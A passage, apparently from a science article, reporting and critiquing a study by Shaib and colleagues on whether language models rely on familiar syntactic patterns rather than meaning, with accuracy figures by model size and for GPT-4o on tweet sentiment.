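| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites but kept the usual pattern, accuracy stayed at 90% or more.

Despite the drop, the models' use of the pattern may have been reasonable, because the sentences were deliberately vague and said only that one thing is associated with another. If a sentence says that a person is associated with something, the pattern may be the only clue to whether the missing word is a birthplace or an occupation. A model that has learned to use this clue will go wrong when the pattern belongs to another type of fact, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information for a better rule. Repeating the experiment with sentences that name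 the relation would show whether the models still follow the pattern.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in finished models, without training them further. They counted a pattern as familiar for a given question if the model answered correctly when they used it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms and measured accuracy again. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. They call this result speculative because they don't know whether GPT-4o's training data included these patterns.

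The way they sorted the patterns is also a problem. A model that has just answered a question correctly will probably do so again after a small change of wording, whatever the reason for its first success. Some difference would therefore appear even if the model had never linked patterns to tasks. For models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, an experimenter can avoid this by using that data to decide which patterns are familiar.
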